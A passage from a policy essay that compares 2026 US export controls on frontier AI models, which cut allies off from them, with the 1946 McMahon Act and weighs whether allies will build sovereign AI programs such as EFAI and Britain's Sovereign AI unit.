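| Limited release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | Finished product | About eight weeks for Australia |
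| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Use of either model by any foreign national | Finished product | 18 days |
| Preview of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Use of the model by any company outside the preview | Finished product | 13 days |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Chips without a license, in five countries | Materials | Still in force |

Washington has done much less to withhold information. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees came closest, since it stopped people from using a model they may have helped build. American developers already keep their best training methods from everyone, including each other, so the government has had little need to forbid sharing. The November rule abolished the special export category for model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created.

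None of these acts weakened an American promise of protection either. Still, an ally that relies on an American model to find flaws in its power grid is less safe when it loses that model. The Strategist suggests a more troubling motive for exclusivity, since a government planning cyberattacks would not want other countries to fix the flaws it hopes to use. No American official has given this as a reason for restricting allies' access.

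### Offers to allies

The United States has been trying to sell allies more AI over the same period. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages for sale abroad, from chips and data centers to models and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy and chips. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration.

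These offers are more generous than anything Attlee received from Truman. A country that buys a full package gets access to models and working data centers, and it can learn a lot from running them. But it becomes more dependent on American suppliers, and the offers do not protect it from a later refusal. Britain and Australia had already joined Pax Silica when the June order shut them out of Fable 5, and Singapore had been a member for eleven months when the new chip rule took effect.

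### How this compares with 1946

The June order was far shorter and narrower than the McMahon Act. The Act kept American weapon designs from Britain for almost twelve years, about 240 times as long as the order lasted. It also covered the whole field of atomic energy, so Britain could not buy a slightly older reactor or a bomb from a competing American supplier. A British company that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could switch the same day to Opus 4.8 or an OpenAI model.

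The legal difference may matter more to allies in the long run. Truman could not have resumed the exchange on his own, because Congress had written the ban into law. Lutnick imposed and lifted the June controls by letter, and both chip rules were regulations that the Commerce Department could withdraw. Controls that are this easy to lift can also be imposed again without warning. Rasser argues that American decisions have become so unpredictable that allies are already looking for ways around the United States. He would prefer a permanent agency with legal deadlines and court review. He also wants American AI to spread, which gives him a reason to stress the harm of cutting customers off, but the terms on which Lutnick lifted the controls support his argument.

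Roosevelt's eight-month restriction of the wartime exchange is a closer precedent, which was also an executive decision that a president could reverse. Churchill negotiated the terms for ending it, whereas in 2026 the Commerce Department settled the terms with Anthropic, and no allied government was a party to them.

Washington also broke no promise in June 2026 comparable to those it broke in 1946. Britain had no such promise about frontier models, only the ordinary expectation that a company will keep serving its customers. ENISA had the best grounds for complaint, because Anthropic had invited it into Glasswing and then had to withdraw the invitation, but that invitation came from a company and was less than a month old.

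## The case that withholding AI will produce independent frontier programs

The June order was in force for 18 days and broke no promise to an allied government. Its critics think it did lasting damage anyway, because every ally has now seen Washington cut off an American model overnight.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make this case most directly in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, published on 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls. In their view, foreign governments and businesses learned from the order that "depending on American AI is itself a risk", so it is rational for them to look for another supplier. A government can lock away enriched uranium without consequences, they argue, but hundreds of millions of people already rely on deployed AI models, and withdrawing one hurts customers who had planned around it.

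On this argument, even brief, rare cut-offs can push allies to build their own frontier models. A ministry that builds its cyber defenses around a foreign model has to consider the next ten years and what future American presidents might do. Before June, it could treat a cut-off as a remote possibility. It can no longer do so, even though lifting the order restored access to Fable 5.

Contracts don't help much either. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a law firm's note written three days after the order, explains that most AI vendors' standard terms leave this risk with the customer. A government order often releases the vendor from providing the service, while the customer usually still has to pay. A large buyer can negotiate better terms, but no contract can oblige an American company to break American law. An ally that wants certainty therefore needs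 either a guarantee from Washington or a model that Washington cannot switch off.

*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that when Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips or models. He came home without even an informal assurance.

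Reiners thinks the fears are overblown. He regards the June order as a hasty reaction to a reported jailbreak, and points out that the White House would have less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies if it wanted to. But he thinks fear of an American "kill switch" now drives European policy, so he wants Washington to offer the guarantee. This concession is important because the prediction that allies will build their own models depends on what they believe about Washington, and they can act on that belief even if it is wrong.

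At the G7 summit in June, Lutnick suggested giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the best American models. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, the Washington think tank that also published Reiners, doubts that this would reassure anyone, because Washington could withdraw access at will and allies would compete for a place on the list. Attlee had a similar problem with wartime promises that depended on one president's goodwill.

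In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Kerry (2026) writes that the June order "brands allies as adversaries". Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, compares the order to Edward Snowden's leaks that year about American surveillance. The leaks sent Europeans looking for alternatives to American technology companies, and President Obama made matters worse by assuring Americans that the surveillance did not apply to them. The June order made the same distinction between citizens and foreigners.

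The comparison is good evidence that distrust can last, but poor evidence that it leads to independence. Obama's reforms did not end the distrust, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Yet thirteen years after Snowden, Europe still relied so heavily on American cloud companies that the European Commission was proposing a law about it in the same month as the order.

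American officials have accepted the same reasoning about China. Reiners notes that in 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China because it thought that refusing to sell them would hand the market to Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. It would be odd if refusal pushed a rival toward its own suppliers but had no such effect on allies.

A long ban could also send expertise abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite estimates that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained in other countries, and that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American developers are foreign-born. Few of them would move home over losing their own company's best models for 18 days, but some probably would if such a ban lasted a year, and they would take their knowledge with them, as Penney did.

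### What allies have announced

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, with the backing of the European Commission. The French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment in support of "sovereign" European AI.

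The lab's initial funding is more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The same article reports that the lab is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers and is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. If the total includes that money, the governments are mostly contributing computer time.

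Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026) puts that contribution at 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on a GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models, so this amounts to about 11,400 chips running nonstop all year. Under the Diffusion Rule, Poland alone could have imported the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips.

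EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory doing open research on new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, rather than trying to copy Fable 5. That may be sensible, since Europe is unlikely to win by doing what American companies already do with far more chips. But it means EFAI could succeed as a laboratory while European companies still pay to use American models for everyday work.

Britain has spread its money across many small companies. The government launched its Sovereign AI unit on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. The unit works like a venture capital fund but can also offer visas and time on national supercomputers. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* gives the unit's purpose as making Britain "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" and reducing its reliance on a few foreign technology companies. A startup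 can receive up to a million GPU-hours, equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* puts a typical investment at £1 million to £10 million.

In October the chancellor added £60 million to the government's fund for British AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the wider package as a way to cut British dependence on other countries, and quotes Narayan, the AI minister, as saying that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". But the package also includes a laboratory for detecting biological threats, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for using American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than three times the amount added to the fund.

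Sovereign AI made its most ambitious investment on 11 November, when it joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer in London and Bristol. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) does not give the state's share. The other investors include CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company.

In Japan the response came from a company, Sakana, which Graylin and Rosenwasser call the country's leading AI laboratory. Sakana marketed its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this and two other releases as direct responses to the American order. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government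 published a model built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Training a large model takes longer than a day or two, so these developers must have started well before 12 June. The order can only have influenced when they released their models and how they advertised them. Sakana's slogan is still useful evidence because companies advertise what they think customers want, and by late June Sakana evidently thought some customers wanted protection from Washington.

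### What was already under way

One useful test of the British case is to ask what officials in Attlee's government had started before Truman refused to help, and whether they did more afterwards. Applying the same test to the June order weakens the claim that it created these programs.

| Date | Step | Money | Relation to the order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The EU announces funding for AI "gigafactories" (very large data centers) | €20 billion, public and private | 16 months before |
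| 16 April 2026 | Britain launches Sovereign AI | £500 million | Eight weeks before |
| Early June 2026 | The Commission proposes the Cloud and AI Development Act | Largely from existing programs, governments and companies | Days before |
| 8 June 2026 | Britain announces a sovereign compute strategy | £400 million for computing; £1.1 billion for the chip industry | Four days before |
| 8 June 2026 | Cosine presents Lumen Sovereign | No public figure | Four days before |
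| 30 July 2026 | The EU opens bidding for up to seven gigafactories | €10 billion on offer | After, but continues the 2025 plan |
| September 2026 | 19 EU countries launch a joint industrial AI project | Over €10 billion | After, but probably in preparation earlier |
| 24 October 2026 | Britain enlarges its Sovereign AI fund | £60 million | After; new money |
| 2 December 2026 | Seven countries launch EFAI | Over €1 billion | After; at least partly new money |

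The British startup Cosine announced Lumen in the week before the order, so the order did not prompt the project. Cosine wants Lumen to be what it calls the country's first sovereign frontier model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists eleven companies that signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it, including BT, HSBC, Lloyds and BAE Systems. Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, and the government had given the company computing time in April. One of Cosine's founders said then that it had been pitching this kind of independence to defense companies for two years.

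Prime Minister Starmer announced his compute strategy on the same day as Lumen, in a week when the government also invested £1.1 billion in the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). Britain's biggest commitments to AI independence in 2026 therefore all came before the order, and the £60 million that followed it is small by comparison.

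The EU's plans were also well advanced. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to reduce what the Commission calls "critical external dependencies" by supporting research, expanding data centers and steering public contracts toward European cloud companies. Bristows expects most of the money to come from existing EU programs, national governments and private investors. The order did not shape the legal text or the funding, though it may help the proposal through the European Parliament. CEPA reports that even the members friendliest to technology companies called the cut-off a wake-up call. One of them, the former Meta executive Aura Salla, said Europe had to "build our own frontier AI".

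The AI gigafactories are the clearest case of the EU announcing an old plan again with a larger figure. The European Commission dates the plan to February 2025, when its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the EU would mobilize €20 billion. By July 2026 the headline figure had risen to €30 billion, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) found only about €1 billion committed. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the offer at €10 billion. The €30 billion is probably the total the EU hopes to attract, the €10 billion the public money on offer, and the €1 billion the part already set aside. Stan also notes that the chips would still be American, so Washington could refuse to sell them.

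The joint project that 19 EU countries launched in September is harder to classify. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that more than €10 billion should go into European industrial technologies. Nineteen governments rarely agree on anything that large within three months, so they had probably started before June. Kerry's figure of 46 countries funding some 135 sovereign AI projects shows that many countries want independence, but it has the same weakness as evidence. He published it less than three weeks after the order, when almost all of those projects must already have existed.

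The argument fits the EU reasonably well if earlier American refusals are included, since the Diffusion Rule had put 17 EU members under a chip cap in January 2025, a month before von der Leyen's announcement. It still fits Britain badly, because Britain wanted its own AI companies while the American government was refusing it very little. Washington had placed Britain in the top tier for chips, and British officials were testing Mythos Preview in the same month that Sovereign AI began.

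A better defense is that refusal leads governments to turn precautions into programs. Britain approved its first plutonium reactor in December 1945 but did not order a weapon until January 1947, nine months after Truman refused to share. On this view, the data centers and startup funds of early 2026 were only precautions that gave governments some latency in AI, and the order gave ministers a reason to go further. EFAI fits this account because the seven countries launched it less than six months after the order, and it is the one large addition that looks new. It is still a modest step, though. Its founders also name China as a source of dependence, and at least some of its computing capacity may come from public machines that Europe would have built anyway.

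Allies have also started to pool their resources. *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026) describes a deal that gives Canadian researchers and startups access to EU-funded supercomputers, including Jupiter in Germany. At the Paris summit where EFAI began, eight European companies, including Airbus, BMW and the French AI developer Mistral, promised to speed up AI development in Europe (Euronews, *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit*, 2026). Reiners thinks the EU and Canada want more bargaining power with Washington as well as alternatives to it. Some of this activity may therefore be a way to get better terms from American suppliers, much as the British hydrogen bomb helped Macmillan regain American cooperation in 1958.

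Nobody knows whether a firm American guarantee would have changed European plans, because Washington has not offered one, just as it never made Attlee a firm offer of weapons in 1946. If Viola had obtained such a guarantee and the Commission had then dropped its proposed law, that would be strong evidence that American refusal leads allies to seek independence.

### What refusal did to China

No ally has faced anything like the American restrictions on China. For more than three years, the United States has limited Chinese purchases of advanced chips and the machines that make them. If refusal speeds up self-reliance, the effect should be easiest to see in China.

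Chinese models have come very close to American ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser place DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM at or near the frontier, at a fraction of the cost. Bristows, slightly more cautious, says that open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen often outperform larger closed ones, but usually several months later.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American refusal forced China to develop cheap, efficient models and then give them away. They point to OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Developers who shop around on such a service probably care more than most about price, so these figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

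China has made less progress on chips. DeepSeek's models can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but running a model is less demanding than training one. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work, though China has plenty of electricity.

As with the bomb, knowledge of how to build AI has spread more easily than the means to build it. American controls have done little to stop Chinese developers from learning how to train good models, but they seem to have limited how many chips those developers can use.

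It is less clear that the controls made China more self-reliant than it would otherwise have been. Beijing's 2015 industrial plan already aimed to replace foreign chips with domestic ones, long before the controls. Chinese developers also still use foreign chips. CEPA notes that they found other ways to get computing power, so the quality of their models is partly evidence of gaps in the controls.

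After the United States relented and approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying the chip, though it was better than anything they could get at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the aim was to push demand toward Chinese manufacturers. De Gaulle similarly turned down Polaris after France had started paying for its own missiles. A government that has invested in a domestic industry needs customers for it, so a foreign supplier that returns with a better product threatens that industry.

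If that is right, refusing an ally may be much easier than winning it back. But China and Gaullist France both wanted independence for its own sake, while a country like the Netherlands or Canada might be relieved to buy American chips again.

### From more programs to proliferation

An American official might accept this argument and still ask why it matters if France, an ally, has its own frontier model. The usual answer is proliferation, an increase in the number of actors that can build or control a dangerous technology.

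For AI, building means training a frontier model from scratch, and controlling means holding a copy of the weights and running them without anyone's permission. A British bank that uses Fable 5 can do neither, so Anthropic can cut it off. Rio's city government controls the version of Qwen it downloaded, though it probably could not have trained Qwen itself. A model can also remain dangerous after better ones appear, just as a bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city. A model that can find serious flaws in every major operating system will keep that ability, although defenders will have had time to repair some of the flaws.

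The simplest way that withholding AI leads to proliferation is by increasing the number of frontier developers. Each one has to keep its models from misbehaving, judge when they are safe to release, and resist pressure to hurry. Haste contributed to the Windscale fire, and a new laboratory trying to prove its country's independence could face similar pressure.

Open-weight release probably matters more, because it gives control to everyone at once. Allies that fear a kill switch want models they can run on their own machines, and downloadable weights are the easiest way to provide them. A newcomer with few customers also has good reason to give its model away. But a developer can't switch off copies that are on other people's computers. Anthropic could keep Fable 5 switched off until it had trained a new filter, while the Chinese developer Moonshot could not do that with its open-weight Kimi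 models.

Bristows compares this with the 1990s, when Washington tried to stop the export of strong encryption software and gave up after it became freely available around the world. The lawyers point out that AI differs because American companies keep their best models on their own computers, and because a frontier model usually needs a data center to run. Both barriers weaken as open-weight models improve. If open-weight models were, say, six months behind closed ones at finding software flaws, anyone with enough hardware could have downloaded something comparable to Mythos Preview by October 2026.

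Refusal may also lead allies to adopt Chinese models. Singapore built its national model on Qwen, and the United Arab Emirates built K2-Think on it. Reiners expects Europeans to be tempted as well, even though the EU now calls China a "systemic rival", because Chinese open-weight models perform about as well as American ones, cost much less to run and offer an alternative to dependence on Washington. This adds little to proliferation directly, since the weights were already public, but it reduces Washington's influence over how those countries use AI. A Singaporean company that runs Qwen on its own machines does not have to accept American safeguards, report misuse to an American developer or worry about losing access. France gained the same kind of freedom by building its own nuclear plants, and used it to help Israel.

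More programs also mean more places from which someone can steal weights. Even the Manhattan Project failed to stop Klaus Fuchs from spying. CEPA mentions reports that China gained access to Mythos despite its limited release. A startup with a few dozen employees is unlikely to protect its weights better than Anthropic does, and an enemy needs to steal them only once. The danger is smaller if the new program falls well behind the frontier, because its weights would be less valuable.

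The most serious harm may come later, if governments ever want to slow AI development together. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would already be difficult, and every additional country with a frontier program would have to join it or at least tolerate it. That country's engineers, investors and ministers would have just spent billions to avoid depending on others. France is a discouraging precedent. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, de Gaulle refused to sign, and France conducted atmospheric tests until 1974. It had tested its first bomb only three years before the treaty and was unwilling to stop while it was still catching up.

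This channel depends on the newcomer having a program close enough to the frontier to matter and wanting to go faster than the others. European governments have been more willing than the US government to regulate AI, so a European frontier program might give cautious governments more influence over an agreement. Attlee reasoned similarly when he wanted both international control of atomic energy and a British bomb, but he got only the bomb.

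### The danger of too few developers

Many people in allied countries would say that having only a few AI developers is a greater danger than adding more, which is the danger this argument has focused on so far. If the best models do a large share of the world's research, programming and cyber defense, whoever controls them has enormous power over everyone else. An American president could use that power against an ally in a trade dispute, or a company could use it against its own government. Reiners thinks Washington already wants allies to stay loyal to American technology while reserving the right to exploit their dependence when it suits.

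Bevin objected to an American monopoly for a similar reason, though he did not think the Americans were wicked. Several independent AI suppliers would make it harder to cut off a country completely, and their researchers could check one another's safety claims.

How much weight this argument deserves depends partly on which danger seems worse. As more people control powerful models, accidents, theft and criminal misuse become more likely and abuse of a monopoly less likely. The kind of developer matters too. A European laboratory that matched the best American models and kept its weights secure would do a lot to limit American power while adding only one more organization that could make a terrible mistake. A laboratory a year behind would limit that power much less, because customers who needed the best model would still have to buy American, but it could give criminals a dangerous model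 if it published its weights.

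## The case that allies cannot or will not follow Britain and France

Only a European laboratory close to the frontier would do much to limit American power, and many analysts doubt that any ally will build one. Some think allies lack the money, chips and cheap electricity to do so. Others think allies could build one but would be unwise to try, since they can rent American models and keep a cheaper alternative in reserve. If either group is right, the June order will lead to more supercomputers and some useful research, but nothing comparable to the British bomb of 1952.

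### Fourteen hours of American spending

EFAI, the laboratory that seven European countries launched in December 2026, is the newest allied response and one of the largest. Le Fil IA reports that the laboratory has 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. The article is a machine-written summary of another French report, so the number could be wrong. It is plausible, though, because at a rental price of around $2.50 an hour the computing time would be worth $250 million a year, which is consistent with the laboratory's starting budget of a little over €1 billion.

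The leading American developers don't publish regular counts of their chips, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that his company would have well over a million running by the end of that year. A million chips use 100 million GPU-hours in just over four days. EFAI is also small compared with Europe's own plans. The Associated Press reports that each of the EU's seven proposed gigafactories should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, about nine times EFAI's share.

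The gap in money is even wider. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make combined capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day.

| Allied commitment | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in Finland | €388 million | 5 hours |
| EFAI's initial funding | Over €1 billion | 14 hours |
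| British public computing to 2030 | Up to £2 billion | 32 hours |
| Seven EU gigafactories, public and private money | €30 billion hoped for | 17 days |

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Amazon also builds warehouses, and much of the new computing capacity will be used to answer customers' requests, not to train models. Still, Europe is starting with little capacity. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy proposals for Europe, puts the continent's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5 percent. Brussels Signal's *Europe’s unbreakable dependency on American AI* puts it at 5 to 10 percent, against 60 to 75 percent for the United States.

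### What Britain's atomic budget would buy today

Britain spent about 0.1 percent of its national output on atomic energy between 1946 and 1953. Its output is now roughly £3 trillion a year, so the same share would be £3 billion a year, or £24 billion over eight years. The EU hopes to build its gigafactories for about €43,000 per chip, including buildings. At that price, £3 billion a year would buy around 80,000 chips a year.

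Current British plans fall well short of this. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030. Spread over five years, that is less than a seventh of the atomic share. The plan covered in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* is worth £1.1 billion, or about four months of spending at that share. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a much larger request from industry, fairly close to the eight-year total.

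Britain could therefore afford an AI program on the scale of its atomic one. But the United States is now making a far bigger effort than it did in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project took about 0.25 percent of American output, while the four companies' investments in 2026 come to more than 2 percent. Britain got its bomb for roughly a sixth of what the Manhattan Project cost, at the exchange rates of the time. A sixth of what the four companies are investing this year would be about £90 billion, which is 3 percent of British output and more than Britain spends on defense.

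A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's spending, though. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, so EFAI's yearly allotment would cover 35 such runs. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, and V3, released in December 2024, is old by AI standards. The largest runs cost much more. According to CFG, the cost of training a frontier model has grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds. Even so, £3 billion a year would pay for a run of that size. Cost alone therefore doesn't rule out a British frontier model, but it makes a lasting place at the frontier look very unlikely.

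### How models differ from bombs

Frontier AI models become outdated much faster than early nuclear weapons did. A bomb of 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1960, so Britain and France had to succeed only once to have a weapon that mattered. A frontier model loses its lead within months, so an ally that trained an excellent one in 2027 would need a better one in 2028, probably at more than twice the cost. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) observes that even rich governments struggle to pay for one generation of models after another.

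This counts heavily against programs that aim for the frontier, but much less against programs with modest goals. A hospital can keep using last year's model to summarize patients' notes, but a cyber defender with last year's model may face an attacker with this year's. Early in 2026, Brussels Signal hoped that progress would slow and let Europe catch up, but progress has sped up since then.

Dependence on foreign chips is probably the strongest reason to doubt that allies can repeat what Britain and France did. When the Americans and their partners bought up the Congo's uranium, French prospectors found uranium in France, near Limoges, within about three years. American companies design most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. An ally cut off from these chips would have to build its own chip industry, which takes far longer than three years.

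A good example is LUMI-AI, a supercomputer that Bull, now owned by the French state, will build with European cooling and networking but chips from the American company AMD (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). Bull's partial sale to General Electric upset de Gaulle's government in 1964. A purchase like LUMI-AI replaces dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. That is still some improvement, because chips already delivered keep working after Washington blocks further sales.

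Allies control some essential parts of the supply chain themselves. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC's factories are just as hard to replace. Brussels Signal's claim that Europe "holds no real cards on AI" is therefore overstated. But this leverage is hard to use. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, it would cut off chips that Europe itself needs. Chicago Policy Review adds that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington will try to replace it with domestic production.

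Britain had similar leverage in 1948, when the Americans badly wanted the uranium ore in its stockpile. It gave up most of what they asked for and in return got an exchange of information that Cockcroft found disappointing. Allies that control a chokepoint have a reason to bargain before they build, but they may not get a good deal.

The ease of cutting off access can also give allies a reason to build their own AI. Key writes in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond to the June order. George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, argues that Britain needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that others could cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

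Yet the same feature makes sharing safer for the United States. Once an American had explained Hanford to a British engineer, nobody could take the explanation back, which is why Fuchs did so much damage to the case for cooperation. A developer that lets British customers use a model on American computers gives away far less and can cut off their access if something goes wrong. The United States therefore has less reason to refuse its allies completely, and they may never face an exclusion like the twelve years that followed the McMahon Act.

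Private ownership of AI also makes a long refusal less likely. No American company stood to lose foreign sales of atomic bombs in 1946, so Congress heard no complaints from exporters. AI developers depend on customers around the world to justify their enormous investments, and they object when the government blocks sales to those customers.

For allied governments, though, private ownership makes a program harder to start. The McMahon Act in effect sent British scientists home by denying them access to American work. AI researchers today can earn far more in California, where most of the capital is, than at home. CFG reports that about 30 percent of Europe's most valuable startups moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, and that European companies received 6 percent of the world's venture capital for AI startups in 2023. An ally could spend years helping a national champion, only for it to move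 abroad.

Finally, an ally that loses access to American models can download an open-weight one that is only some months behind, an option Britain and France did not have with the bomb. This greatly weakens the case for training a model from scratch, because losing American service would not leave the ally without AI. Adapting open-weight models also offers limited independence at low cost, as Singapore's SEA-LION program has done with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. But the developers could stop publishing their best work, leaving everyone else with an aging model that they would have to improve on their own.

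### Australia's case for bargaining

The United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, reached the opposite conclusion from Graylin and Rosenwasser about the lesson of the June order. It argues that Australia should not try to build a frontier model, because doing so would be expensive and would probably fail. It points out that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all invested billions in domestic AI, and none has produced a model as good as the leading American or Chinese ones.

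That discouraging record is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1950 Britain had been building atomic plants for several years and had no bomb either. The six countries also had different aims, and most had little reason to hurry because they could buy American models the whole time.

The Centre's stronger argument is that a country needs the best model available to find malware or support troops on a battlefield, and that choosing a weaker domestic model could leave it less safe. The Centre therefore wants Australia to spend its money on critical minerals, data centers and specialized training data, and to use diplomacy to influence how Washington shares AI.

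It makes several proposals:

- Trusted allies would get priority access to the most powerful models.
- Alternatively, developers could offer their strongest models only to national security agencies and vetted organizations, for defensive purposes. OpenAI already gives different users different levels of access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model.
- Independent experts would examine reported jailbreaks, so that governments blocked a model only on evidence that others could check.
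- Australia's AI Safety Institute and its counterparts in other countries would help with this testing.

The proposal on jailbreaks would have been useful in June, when officials had one report from Amazon and no agreed way of judging it. It also lets allies offer Washington more than ordinary customers do in return for access, because allies that can test models well make American releases safer.

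Richard Marles, Australia's defense minister, called the export controls "teething problems". The Centre contrasts this with a prediction by Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, that American licensing of models is inevitable but will have no consistent rules. Australia could then be waiting in a long line without knowing who decides its place.

### Tiers of trusted allies

If Washington won't treat all foreigners alike, it will need some way to rank them. Key describes *Europe 2031*, a report that a group of European researchers and investors published in the same week as the order. In its scenario, the quality of a country's AI depends on its alliance with the United States. Britain is in the top tier because it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most of the EU is one tier below.

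Allies could also lose access without any hostility, according to the report. Demand for AI may grow faster than companies can build data centers, and if computing power runs short, Americans may serve themselves first. An official promise of access would not help an ally much then unless it also reserved capacity.

Chicago Policy Review also expects tiers of access, and calls the result "export-grade intelligence". An American fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery, but a developer can keep changing what a hosted model does for a particular customer. Two allies using a model with the same name might therefore get quite different abilities from it. The article recommends that Washington agree on a framework before hasty decisions turn into a permanent hierarchy. The framework should tell allies what determines their level of access, when Washington can restrict it, and how they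 are protected from a sudden cut-off. In return, allies in the higher tiers would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit what they pass on.

The 1958 agreement between the United States and Britain limited what either side could pass on to others and, after the first ten years, required a year's notice before either side stopped exchanging information. An ally with a year to prepare for losing access to a model would be in a far better position than one with 90 minutes. But the 1958 agreement had the support of Congress. A list of trusted partners that a commerce secretary could rewrite by letter would be more like Roosevelt's aide-mémoire at Hyde Park, which lacked that support.

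Tiers also create resentment among the countries left out, as de Gaulle's France was in 1958. If a country can reach the top tier by bringing useful abilities of its own, as Britain did, the tiers will reward the programs they are meant to make unnecessary.

Even Britain can't take the top tier for granted. *Locked in*, a November 2026 report by the London think tank IPPR, reports that the United States has asked developers to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute, one of Britain's best claims to special treatment. IPPR doubts that Britain can control a chokepoint on its own, even with ambitious reforms. It recommends that Britain manage its dependence on American models jointly with other middle powers, which together might have too much to offer for Washington to ignore them.

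This plan requires more than negotiation, because a group of countries can become indispensable only by building things. CFG makes the same connection in its proposal for a "CERN for AI", named after the shared European physics laboratory near Geneva. The participating countries would govern it jointly and give it enough computing power to train frontier models. If they ever funded it at that level, it would be an independent program.

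### AI latency

A month before the June order, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) suggested a middle course, taken directly from the nuclear record, in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. They think Europe has no realistic hope of competing at the frontier, but they also reject the advice simply to adopt American AI as fast as possible, because that would leave Europe with nothing to fall back on in a crisis. They propose "AI latency", the capacity to produce a "good enough" model quickly if access to the best ones suddenly ends.

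Their nuclear model is Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry, plenty of separated plutonium and the engineering skill to make weapons fairly quickly, yet has never made any. They want a coalition of willing European countries, each with a strong national center for open-source AI, to do five things:

1. **Adapt existing models.** A permanent laboratory would fine-tune leading open-weight models and distill them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. SEA-LION is the example to follow.
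2. **Share data and computing power.** Europe would keep good specialized data, and enough chips for serious training, on its own soil.
3. **Develop people.** European engineers would learn every stage of the work, from preparing data to testing safety, so that foreign suppliers were not the only ones who understood it.
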